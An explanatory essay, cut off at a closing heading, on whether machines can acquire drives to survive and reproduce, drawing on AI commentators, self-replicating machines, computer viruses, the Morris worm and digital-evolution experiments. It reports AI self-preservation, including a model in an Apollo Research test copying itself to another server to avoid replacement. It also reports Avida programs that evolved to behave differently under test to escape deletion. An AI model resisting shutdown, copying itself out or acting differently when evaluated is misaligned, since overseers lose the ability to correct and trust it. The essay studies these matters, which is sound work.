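# Could an artificial system develop drives to survive and reproduce? What self-replicating programs show

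## What would count as a survival or reproductive drive in a machine?

Psychologists have long used the word "drive" for the dispositions that lead animals to feed, flee from danger and breed. People have also long asked whether a machine could have such a drive, and the question has become practical with computer viruses and, more recently, AI systems that interfere with attempts to switch them off. Some hold that people could program a survival instinct into a machine, or that a machine could learn one. Others hold that a machine can only imitate an instinct. In their view, it might produce the right words and movements, but it would not care whether it continued to exist.

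Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the first view. In a talk covered by Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he called current AI systems "imitation humans". They learn from text written by people who wanted, among other things, to stay alive, and Russell expects a system that imitates this writing to acquire the same objectives. Ciaunica (2026) takes the other side in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. She imagines an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly and begs not to be turned off, and concludes that it would be "at best a functional mimic" with no experience of its own. Her conclusion depends on the metaphysical premise that only living, self-producing things can be conscious, which many readers will not share.

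Russell makes a claim about machines' objectives and the behaviour that follows from them, while Ciaunica denies that machines feel anything, so they do not quite contradict each other. A machine could plead, hide and copy itself just as Russell fears, and Ciaunica could still be right that it felt nothing. In much of the wider debate, too, one side is discussing behaviour and the other experience, so it helps to define the terms early.

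### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | A standing disposition to act so that some condition, such as staying in operation, continues or returns | Hunger, which sends a person to the kitchen until they have eaten |
| Final goal | Something a system pursues for its own sake | Playing the piano for pleasure |
| Instrumental goal | Something a system pursues because it helps with another goal | Saving money to buy the piano |
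| Self-preservation | Behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged, whatever causes it | A phone that dims its screen when the battery is low |
| Self-replication | The production by a system of a working copy of itself, which can copy itself in turn | A strawberry plant that sends out a runner, which roots and sends out runners of its own |
| Replicator | Anything that exists in copies and whose features affect how often copying happens | A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to send it on |
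| Computer virus and worm | A virus copies itself into other programs; a worm spreads between machines as a program of its own | An infected game that a friend passes on (virus); a program that mails itself to a whole address book (worm) |
| Selection | The change in a population when inherited differences affect how many copies each variant leaves | A lawn where years of mowing have left mostly low-growing weeds |
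| Reinforcement learning | Training that makes actions more likely when a numerical reward follows them | A dog that sits more often because sitting has earned it treats, with a number in place of the treat |
| Language model | A system that developers train to continue text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks | The system behind a chatbot |
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that make up a model; to copy a model is to copy these | A large file on a disk, which copies like any other file |
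| Agent | A system that chooses actions over several steps; for language models, one that has tools | A chatbot that looks up flights, compares them and books one |
| Shutdown resistance | Interference by a system with an attempt to switch it off | A laptop that halts its own shutdown because a document is unsaved |
| Capability and propensity | What a system can do when asked, as against what it tends to do unasked | Most drivers can run a red light; few make a habit of it |

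None of these terms implies feeling. The laptop with the unsaved document fully meets the definition of shutdown resistance, but nobody thinks it wants to live.

### Five senses of "it tries to survive"

People sometimes use "survival drive" to mean only that a thing persists. A granite boulder outlasts people, and a forgotten computer file may too. But nothing the boulder does helps it last, so it has no disposition to survive and therefore no drive.

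A thing can also follow a built-in rule, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it returns to its charger on a low battery and then resumes cleaning. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses this example in an essay on AI shutdown tests, which Digi24 published in Romanian as *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*. He says the vacuum alarms nobody because its behaviour is simple and was put there by its designers. The vacuum has a drive by the definition above, since it acts to restore its charge whenever the charge falls. But the drive covers only what the rule covers, so the vacuum does nothing to get out if its owner drops it in a skip.

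Selection can produce self-protective behaviour without a designer. Rabbits run from foxes, probably because rabbits that ran left more young than those that did not. Peter Marshall points out that selection is a historical process in a population and gives no individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive. Similarly, even if we know that a program's behaviour evolved, we still have to find out whether it works as a fixed reflex or as something more like a plan.

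Self-protection may also serve another goal. A courier who cared only about his parcel would still look both ways before crossing the road, because he couldn't deliver it if he were run over. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar argument about AI in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve what people ask of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes this in the same article. However common it would be, self-protection of this kind lasts only as long as it serves the other goal. The courier would have no reason to be careful once the parcel had arrived, or once a second courier could do the job better.

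In the fullest sense, trying to survive means having survival as a final goal, valued for its own sake. Most people value their survival this way, and would step back from an oncoming car even if they had nothing left to do. This is what people usually mean by a will to live.

These senses can overlap because some concern how a disposition arose, whether through selection, programming or training, and others concern whether survival is a means or an end among a system's present goals. Evolution may well have given humans a final goal of staying alive, while training might give a machine only a reflex. So we can't tell whether a machine values its own existence just from knowing that it learned to protect itself and wasn't programmed to.

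### Why survival and reproduction come apart

Reproduction can be divided in much the same way. A popular photograph exists in millions of copies because people copy it, while the photograph itself does nothing. A backup program that includes itself in the backup makes copies by rule, as does a computer virus. Chain letters undergo selection, because the wordings that frighten people into forwarding them remain in circulation. A bakery opens a second branch to sell more bread, and an AI agent might start a second copy of itself to finish a job sooner. In both cases copying is a means to something else, whereas many people want children for their own sake.

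The drives to survive and to reproduce can exist separately, although they are easily confused because they occur together in most animals. A mule avoids danger as sensibly as a horse does but is almost always sterile. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. Selection depends on how many copies a variant leaves, so it can favour a variant even if copying wears out the original. The two can also be separate in machines. A robot vacuum recharges its battery but never makes another vacuum, while a program that copies itself to a new computer and then erases the old copy has reproduced without preserving the original.

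Survival is harder to define for software than for animals. A rabbit's death is irreversible, but a language model's weights stay on the disk when an operator stops the program, and the operator can restart it the next day or run it in a hundred places at once. Peter Marshall concludes that a program does not die when it is switched off, and he adds that running is not enough to count as staying alive. The lining of a rabbit's gut absorbs food and is rebuilt from that food every few days, and the rabbit lives only as long as its body keeps doing this kind of work. An AI system, by contrast, runs on equipment that people maintain.

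Anyone who claims that a model preserves itself should specify what it preserves, such as the running process or the weights. A model could protect its weights from retraining as well as from deletion. Survival and copying sometimes coincide. For example, a model that copied its weights to another server before it was replaced would be replicating in order to survive.

### Butler, Asimov and Wiener

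Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out and applied it to machinery. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), sent to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius, proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People make more of the designs they want, and others may die out, as he thought clocks might once everyone had a watch. Butler expected machines to become the masters of humanity, and he called for all of them to be destroyed immediately. Yet his future machines have no wants, not even a will to survive. Human attendants feed them, repair them and produce their young. The machines would prevail because people found it worthwhile to keep improving them.

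The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), dropped the assumption that a machine must copy itself without help to reproduce. He observed that nearly every existing machine had been made with the help of other machines, and he compared a complicated machine to a city or a society.

The economist Alfred Marshall had by then come closer to describing a drive. In a paper read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he imagined a machine in which a band linked any two wheels that turned together. Each repetition tightened the band, so the machine learned associations. With feedback on its actions, it could also develop instincts to maintain states it had come to favour. Marshall then supposed that the machine made others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run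 longest, and instinct would accumulate over generations. His design combined learning with selection, but the paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it can't have influenced many people.

Isaac Asimov made survival a written rule in his Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in the story "Runaround" (1942). The third law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two, which put human safety first and obedience second. In the story, a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers had strengthened its third law because it was expensive, and it ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the self-protection balance. The robot has a drive to survive in the strict sense, but we can explain everything it does without supposing that it fears anything.

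Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), treated learning and reproduction in machines as matters of engineering. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) defined learning without reference to a mind. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and it learns if it adjusts the rule to do better on a criterion of merit. His example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A program of this type scores each legal move on features such as mobility and the number of pieces, and picks the highest-scoring move. It then reviews finished games and changes how much each feature counts, according to which positions led to wins. After about a day of this, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently, until he had more instruction and practice.

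Wiener anticipated the objection that the designer had built all of this in, and he granted that it was true in one sense. But he replied that the designer had not foreseen the program's habits, or he would have beaten it easily. This answer still bears on the dispute over programmed and learned instincts, because someone can write every line of a learning procedure without knowing what dispositions it will produce. In an earlier article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener had warned that people might not understand how a machine performed a task until long after it had finished.

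Wiener distinguished two kinds of reproduction: a pictorial image, such as a statue, looks like the original, while an operative image does what the original does. He treated a machine as a device that converts input signals into output signals. If an engineer feeds it random electrical noise, the statistics of the output capture how the machine would respond to any input, because over a limited stretch of time noise has some small chance of matching any possible input as closely as one likes. From those statistics the engineer, or another machine, can in principle build a second device that behaves the same way. Wiener offered this as an existence proof and denied that living things reproduce this way.

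He also said that natural selection rests on three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from their parents in heritable ways, and some of those differences make the line more likely to continue. A machine that copied itself with small heritable errors could meet all three conditions without starting with a survival drive. Neither of Wiener's machines had such a drive; the checkers program's criterion was winning at checkers.

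### Bengio and a sceptic

Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, made the best-known current claim that such behaviour has arrived. He told the Guardian that frontier models, the most advanced ones, "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings" (Landymore, *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*). He had voiced the same concern in June 2025, when he launched a non-profit to build a different kind of AI (Fortune, 2025).

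In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that nobody gives these systems a survival goal. He argues that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any other goal, and that imitation may reinforce the tendency because self-preservation is a common theme in human writing. He says a system "seeks" something in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument does not depend on consciousness. In the terms used above, Bengio claims that models protect themselves as a means, perhaps partly out of habits learned from text, but he does not claim that they value their existence for its own sake.

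Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, sets a stricter standard for saying that a machine cares about its survival. He told Quanta Magazine that it would need a body, though not necessarily one with arms and legs. The body's parts must depend on each other and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that this arrangement will last. He imagines a robot that loses a skill when it stops practising and overheats when it practises too much. Asked to do a job, such a robot might suggest leaving it until tomorrow. A language model faces no comparable risk, since a wrong answer does not cause it to fall apart. For Di Paolo, a system that really cared would put its own existence ahead of its users' tasks, so the derived survival goal that Hinton and Bengio describe would not qualify.

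Di Paolo's argument doesn't refute Bengio's claim about behaviour, because a model could fail Di Paolo's test completely and still disable a shutdown script. The Quanta article challenges Bengio's claim by going back to the transcripts. In a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a model copied itself to another server when it faced replacement. The experimenters had first told it that it must promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Strictly, this meets the requirement in Bengio's account that the model have a goal other than survival, but the experimenters pressed that goal so hard that the result is weak evidence of what a model would do under ordinary instructions.

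## How does a program copy itself, and does a computer virus try to survive?

Copying an AI model to another server, as the model in Apollo Research's test did, requires only a file-copying command, which every operating system has. It is harder to see how a machine could build a copy of itself from parts, without a ready-made copier. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a way in the late 1940s, and it applies to organisms as well as software.

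### One description, two uses

Von Neumann began with two beliefs that seem obvious but can't both be true. Living things produce others like themselves, and their descendants have become more elaborate over time. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. A machine needs a complete plan of whatever it builds, as well as the equipment to follow that plan. To build itself, it seems to need a plan that contains a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

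He imagined a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and devices that join or cut. The machine carries a tape with a coded description on it, and it has three units:

- The builder reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts.
- The copier duplicates a tape symbol by symbol, whatever is on it.
- The controller switches the other two on and off in the right order.

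Suppose that the tape describes exactly these three units. The machine then reproduces as follows:

1. The controller starts the builder, which follows the tape and assembles a second builder, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine and releases it.

The tape describes only the three units, not itself, so there is no endless series of plans. The old machine copies the tape for the new one without interpreting it, much as someone can photocopy a recipe in a language they can't read. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls this double use of the tape the fundamental aspect of the design. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the daughter cell. *Self-replication and Computational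 Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) points out that von Neumann separated the two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann also considered whether a machine could copy itself without the tape, by inspecting its own body. He thought this would probably fail. To inspect a working part, the machine has to prod it and see what happens, which may set other parts going and change the original during the inspection. The machine can read a tape repeatedly without changing it.

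The tape may also describe an extra device, which the machine then builds in every generation along with its copy. If an accident changes that part of the tape, the descendants inherit the changed device and can still reproduce, so the scheme allows the inherited variation that evolution needs. An accident in the description of the builder, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

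But the design doesn't include any drive to reproduce. The builder assembles whatever the tape describes. If the tape described a lawnmower, the same three steps would produce a lawnmower with a tape attached.

### A program that prints its own text

One line of Python, a common programming language, is enough to show the double use. The program is harmless, since it only displays some text and stops:

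```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The second half, `print(s % s)`, displays the result of filling in a template. In Python, a `%` after a piece of text means that the text is a template and that whatever follows should fill its gap. Here the template and the filling are both `s`. The run goes like this:

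1. Python stores the text `s = %r; print(s %% s)` under the name `s`.
2. It begins to work through that text as a template, and writes out the opening characters, `s = `.
3. At the gap, `%r`, it inserts the whole stored text, with quotation marks around it.
4. It writes out the rest of the template. The double sign `%%` is how a template represents an ordinary percent sign, so it comes out as `%`.
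5. The screen now shows the original line, character for character.

The stored text plays the same role as von Neumann's tape. Python uses it as a template in the second and fourth steps and copies it unchanged in the third.

Whether a copy inherits a change depends on where in the program the change is made. Python ignores anything that follows a `#`, so a programmer can add the note `# hello` to the end of the line without affecting the run. The printed line won't include the note. If the programmer instead puts the note inside the quotation marks, just before the closing one, the printed line will include it, and so will every line printed by its descendants. Similarly, an animal can pass on a mutation in an egg cell to its young, but not a scar.

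Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. Nothing more happens unless someone saves the printed text and runs it. Cotler and colleagues proved that the ability to carry out any computation does not guarantee the ability to reproduce. They designed a simple artificial world, a row of cells that change by fixed rules, in which small moving processors can in principle carry out any computation. But a processor halts as soon as it meets another one or reaches a cell that another has marked, so processors cannot pass information to each other. As a result, nothing in this world can reproduce in more than a trivial sense. A replicator needs surroundings that can receive its description and act on it.

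### How much a replicator borrows

*Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* (2007), by Webster and Malcolm, sorts replicators by whether they contain a complete description of themselves and whether they contain all the machinery that turns the description into a copy. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an animal, as a tree offers a way to climb to safety. Webster and Malcolm extended the word to what surroundings offer a replicator.

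| | Has all its own copying machinery | Borrows some or all of the machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Contains its own description | Von Neumann's machine with its tape | A virus that infects bacteria and uses the cell to make more viruses |
| Gets its description from outside | A compiler, the program that turns programmers' text into runnable code, when someone feeds it its own text | A page on a photocopier |

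Even within a category, some things borrow more from their surroundings than others. The bacterial virus T4 injects its own genetic material into the cell, so it borrows slightly less than a damaged T4 that couldn't. The classification also depends on where one draws the line between a thing and its surroundings, and Webster and Malcolm say that they are classifying models of reproduction more than reproduction itself. The one-line Python program contains its own description but relies on the Python system to do all the copying. Some computer viruses borrow even more. One that Webster and Malcolm analyze gets its self-description from the operating system, since the computer already stores the virus as a file.

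In *Real artificial life*, David Ackley (2000), a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, described both computers and cells as very "virus-friendly" because they will copy almost any information and then carry out whatever instructions it contains. A virus can be short because it relies on its host to copy and run it. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) gave a typical length of 200 to 4,000 bytes for computer viruses. A byte holds about one letter of text, so the longest of these would fill only a page or two.

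### What Cohen meant by a virus

Fred Cohen had the idea of a computer virus in 1983, as a student in a class taught by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman at the USC Viterbi engineering school. According to the school, Cohen realised that a program that placed copies of itself in other programs would spread like a disease, and Adleman suggested the name. People had already written such programs without calling them viruses. Elk Cloner, a program for the Apple II home computer, had been circulating since 1981.

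*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of a 1984 paper, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Each infected program can then infect others, using the permissions of whoever runs it. If Ben runs Ann's infected word processor, the virus can spread to his programs too.

Cohen defines a virus by what it does to other programs, regardless of harm or purpose. His example of a benign virus asked the user's permission and then compressed program files to save disk space. It counted as a virus because it put a copy of itself into each file it compressed. A worm that only travels between machines is not a virus under this definition, because it leaves other programs unchanged.

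No detection program can identify every virus without mistakes, as Cohen showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). If someone had a perfect detector, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong either way. Spafford notes that a detector could catch every virus by reporting every program as infected, but it would not be useful.

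### Spafford's nine criteria

Computer viruses copy themselves, spread and sometimes hide, so people began to ask whether they were alive. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, checked them against a list of nine properties of living things.

| Property of life | Do computer viruses have it, according to Spafford? |
|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, and not a particular object | Nearly: a virus is a pattern of instructions, though it occupies space only if computer memory counts as space |
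| Self-reproduction | It seems so, but the computer does the copying, and the virus is more like a blueprint |
| A stored description of itself | Yes, and this is the clearest match, because the code serves as a template much as DNA does |
| A metabolism that converts matter or energy | No: the computer uses the electricity, and would use as much if it were running a game |
| Interaction with its surroundings | Yes: viruses examine and alter the systems they run on |
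| Parts that depend on each other | Yes, although someone could take a virus apart and reassemble it in working order, which is impossible with an animal |
| Stability when the surroundings change | Yes: many run on a variety of machines and cope with disk errors or a shortage of storage |
| The ability to evolve | No: programmers write the new variants |
| Growth | Yes: the number of infected systems was doubling roughly every year |

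Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive, and that no improvement could make them alive without drastically changing what "life" means. His answers on reproduction and metabolism depend on separating the virus from the computer that runs it. Ackley rejected that separation, arguing that a running program takes up physical space and uses energy. He said it doesn't matter that another program would have used the same amount, because this energy goes into carrying out this program's instructions. He also pointed to the real effects of Melissa, a virus that was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999 and clogged networks around the world.

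Ackley is right about the energy, but his argument does not show that viruses have anything like hunger. An animal has to keep finding food or it dies, whereas a virus on a floppy disk in a drawer uses no energy and is no worse off when someone takes the disk out ten years later.

Some viruses behave as though they were protecting themselves. Spafford describes one, Den Zuk, that searched for copies of an older virus called Brain and overwrote them. Other viruses hid from scanning programs. If a scanner tried to read the part of the disk where such a virus was stored, the virus intercepted the request and returned what a clean disk would have contained.

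This counts as self-preservation, and a virus that hides whenever a scanner reads the disk has a drive, though one as limited as the robot vacuum's. But Spafford stresses that every such feature came from a programmer, usually one who wanted the virus to be harder to find. Researchers had by then bred programs that evolved without a programmer's edits, but only in closed laboratory systems. A camouflaged virus keeps hiding from a scanner even if nobody reads the scanner's reports, and it does nothing to stop an owner who is about to wipe the disk unless its programmer planned for that.

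### Why some viruses last

Programs can also persist without any self-protection. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, showed in 1991 how to apply the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. The simplest model of this kind has one equation:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

Here I is the share of machines that are infected, and dI/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The spreading rate b is the number of other machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. The clean-up rate d, which is unrelated to the d in dI/dt, is the fraction of infected machines that people clean each day. A new infection requires contact between an infected machine and a clean one, so the first term multiplies I by the clean share, 1 − I. The second term subtracts the machines that people clean, which can then be infected again.

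If b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, then when half the machines have the virus, new infections add 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5% of all machines per day. Clean-up removes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so the infection is still growing. When two thirds are infected, new infections and clean-up both equal about 6.7% per day, and the infected share stops changing. In general, this share settles at 1 − d/b if b is larger than d.

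If people clean machines four times as fast (d = 0.4), the number of infected machines falls no matter how many are infected, and the infection eventually dies out. The table shows an outbreak that begins on 1% of machines, and a second case in which clean-up speeds up after the virus has reached its plateau.

| Day | Share infected with d = 0.1, starting from 1% | Share infected with d = 0.4, starting from two thirds |
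|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 67% |
| 10 | 7% | 11% |
| 20 | 30% | 3% |
| 30 | 57% | 1% |
| 40 | 65% | 0.4% |

The same virus program seems tenacious in the first column and feeble in the second only because its users have changed.

Real viruses fitted the model poorly. In the model, a virus either dies out or becomes very common, unless the two rates are almost equal. In *Fighting Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues used records that IBM had kept since 1990 for several hundred thousand of its customers' PCs. In those records, a successful virus typically increased at a steady pace for about a year and then levelled off on a small fraction of machines. Only about 5% of known viruses turned up, and the ten most common caused two thirds of the incidents.

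Kephart and colleagues thought that the model went wrong partly because it treats every machine as equally likely to infect every other. People exchanged disks with a few friends and workmates, who mostly exchanged disks with each other, so a virus kept arriving at machines that already had it. When the researchers added these cliques to simulations, early growth slowed much as it had in the records. The plateau also fell, but not enough to match the data, so the equation is better for explaining thresholds than for forecasting.

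The same records show how much a virus's survival depended on its surroundings. Until 1992, viruses that infected program files were about as common as those that infected the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Then Windows 3.1 became popular. It crashed easily when a typical file virus was present, and users got rid of the virus, sometimes by wiping the whole disk without knowing what was wrong. This raised d in the equation, and file viruses almost vanished. Boot-sector viruses did well until Windows 95, which warned users about most changes to the boot sector. Viruses that lived in documents then replaced them. These had a higher b because people exchange documents more often than programs.

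The file viruses did nothing to adapt to Windows 3.1. Programmers could adapt, though, and wrote viruses for the new systems.

### The Morris worm

A simple virus may infect the same file again and again until the file grows so large that somebody notices. Programmers therefore made later viruses leave a mark in each file or system they infected and skip any that already had one. Spafford calls the mark a mixed blessing for the virus, because it prevents telltale growth but gives scanning programs something to look for. Defenders can also put the mark on clean machines, as a kind of vaccination, so that the virus skips them.

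In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to spread across the early internet. It carried no code for destroying files. Morris wanted it to go unnoticed, so each new copy checked whether the machine was already infected and normally shut down if it was. But he expected administrators to learn to fake the sign of an existing infection, so he made about one copy in seven keep running regardless.

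Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had greatly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. He had also expected the extra copies to disappear when operators shut their machines down, which they typically did every week or two. If seven copies reached an infected machine in a week, one would stay until the next shutdown. But if seven hundred arrived in a day, a hundred would stay, each using some of the machine's time. Computers slowed drastically or crashed, and administrators noticed within hours. Morris had added the one-in-seven rule to make the worm hard to remove, but it led people to hunt the worm down much sooner than they otherwise might have.

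The worm spread widely and very fast for its time, but nobody knows how many machines it reached. Kephart and colleagues say it spread to hundreds of computers in less than a day, and Spafford puts the number in the thousands. The most familiar figure is 6,000, or a tenth of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. It seems to come from people at MIT, who guessed that the worm had infected about a tenth of their own machines and assumed the same was true elsewhere. Infected machines were hard to count reliably afterwards, because restarting a machine removed the copies running on it.

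The one-in-seven rule is probably the best early example of a survival tactic in a program that spread by itself. It guarded against a threat that had not yet appeared, and it favored persistence over staying hidden. But Morris did this reasoning before he released the program. The copies could not detect that their numbers were exposing them, and could not have changed the ratio if they had. A system that pursued survival as a goal, and could detect that the machines around it were failing, would have had good reason to stop multiplying.

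When Morris learned what was happening, he changed his mind, and he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent it from coming back. According to the court, the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message got through too late to help.

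## Can evolution among programs produce survival behaviour?

Robert Morris chose his worm's one-in-seven rule by imagining what administrators would do. Defences can also arise without anyone planning them, as when rabbits evolved to run from foxes. Since the 1950s, researchers have let programs copy themselves with occasional errors to find out whether software can acquire defences this way.

### What an ordinary virus lacks

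Wiener's three conditions for natural selection also apply to programs. The programs must vary, pass on their differences when copied, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution will occur wherever such conditions are met.

An ordinary computer virus has inheritance, since any change that leaves it working will appear in its copies. Viruses also differ in how well they spread. But they almost never vary on their own, because computers copy files very accurately and the rare error nearly always ruins the program. Thomas Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, concluded that viruses and worms can replicate but can't evolve. He called ordinary machine code "brittle" because very few possible programs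 work.

Random changes are more likely to break machine code than DNA, partly because machine code has far more possible instructions. A 32-bit instruction can take more than four billion values. DNA has only 64 three-letter words, and most of them stand for one of 20 amino acids, so a random change usually produces another meaningful word.

The earliest experiments used self-copying numbers rather than machine code. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nils Aall Barricelli ran them on a computer in Princeton in 1953. He used a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a number. At each step, a number copied itself as many cells away as its value, so a 5 appeared five cells to the right and a −3 three cells to the left. If the copy landed where another number had just been, that number's value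 determined where a further copy would go. When two copies collided, they might produce a new number, such as their sum, or both disappear.

Groups of numbers soon formed that reproduced together. So did parasites, which could copy themselves only next to a host and sometimes destroyed it.

### Tierra

Ray, then an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted real programs to evolve. In 1990 he built Tierra, a simulated computer with only 32 instructions, designed so that programs could survive random changes. The simulation was also a safety measure, because programs that evolved in ordinary machine code might have escaped as viruses that were hard to eradicate. A Tierra program is just data to any other computer.

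Tierra's programs competed for memory and processor time. The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and each program took a short turn on the processor. A program could write only in its own block of memory and in one other block that it reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run its neighbours' instructions.

When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back. Errors moved a program towards the front, and executing either of two difficult instructions successfully moved it towards the back. Faulty programs therefore died early, and the others became more likely to die as they aged.

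Tierra created variation by flipping single bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions that the programs ran and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 that they copied. Ray started the process with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the right size, copied itself there and started again.

The first parasites in Tierra could arise from a one-bit mutation. Tierra programs find their own parts by searching for patterns. The original program marked its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. Flipping one bit turned the first pattern into the second, so when a mutant searched for its end, it stopped at the copying routine. It therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The offspring had no copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But when it searched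 for the missing pattern, it could find it in a neighbouring program and run that program's routine to copy itself.

Because the parasites were short, they copied quickly and multiplied until hosts became scarce. Then their searches failed, the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. In some runs, resistant hosts came to dominate. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) explains that these hosts no longer registered their location in memory, so the parasites couldn't find them.

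| Program | Length in instructions | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, which the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long |
| Improved parasite | 51 | With a neighbour's routine, even when the neighbour was a resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and with the processor time of parasites that tried to use it |
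| Social program | 61 | Only when a similar program lay next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | By sitting between social programs and capturing the processor as one passed it to the other |

When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and size with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite never regained control of its processor, which from then on made hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites to extinction. The whole sequence, up to the appearance of the cheaters, took about a billion instructions.

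Another run lasted fifteen billion instructions. One program from the end of that run had only 36 instructions, but it copied three instructions in each pass through its loop, while the original copied one. The later program had also doubled its share of processor time. Random errors produced both changes, which lasted because they led to more copies. A human programmer might have made the same changes deliberately to speed up copying.

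Selection in Tierra preserved lineages, and it could do so while individual programs lived very short lives, so it isn't quite accurate to say that the programs evolved to stay alive. The only direct harm parasites did to their hosts was to compete with them for space. Resistance helped a host's descendants keep their share of the memory, but it didn't save the host from being killed. In a newly filled memory, most programs reproduced only once before the reaper deleted them.

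Ray was cautious about how far the result would generalise. Tierra had worked at his first attempt, so he didn't know which features of its design were essential. At the highest mutation rates, when all or half of the programs mutated in each generation, the whole population often died out.

### Programs that stopped copying during a test

An experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, produced something closer to deception. He used Avida, a system in which programs that perform calculations on numbers they receive get more processor time and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues include his account in their collection of surprises from evolution experiments.

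Ofria was studying how programs cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, it returned the mutant to the population.

The copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria intended, but then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. A mutant that didn't copy in the test was no faster than its parent, so the system didn't remove it. Back in the main population, it received other numbers and copied quickly. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

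Ofria then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Programs now evolved to perform the calculations that sped up their copying only some of the time. If a program did them half the time, it had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and it could still use them to copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

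An instruction that stopped the copying when certain numbers arrived would be enough for a program to survive the test. The program would not need to represent a test, an experimenter or the danger of deletion. Such an instruction might arise by accident and be useless until a mutation made the same program faster. The test would then delete every equally fast program that lacked the instruction. Lehman and colleagues write that the programs "recognize" the inputs, but this need only mean that the inputs trigger a response, as a coin does in a coin-operated gate.

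The account comes from the experimenter himself and gives no figures for how often the behaviour evolved, so it shows only that the behaviour can evolve. In a gentler example of survival behaviour in Avida, Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) exposed populations to a resource that slowly ran out and found that they could evolve to sleep in response, even though a sleeping program missed opportunities to compete.

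### A soup of random programs

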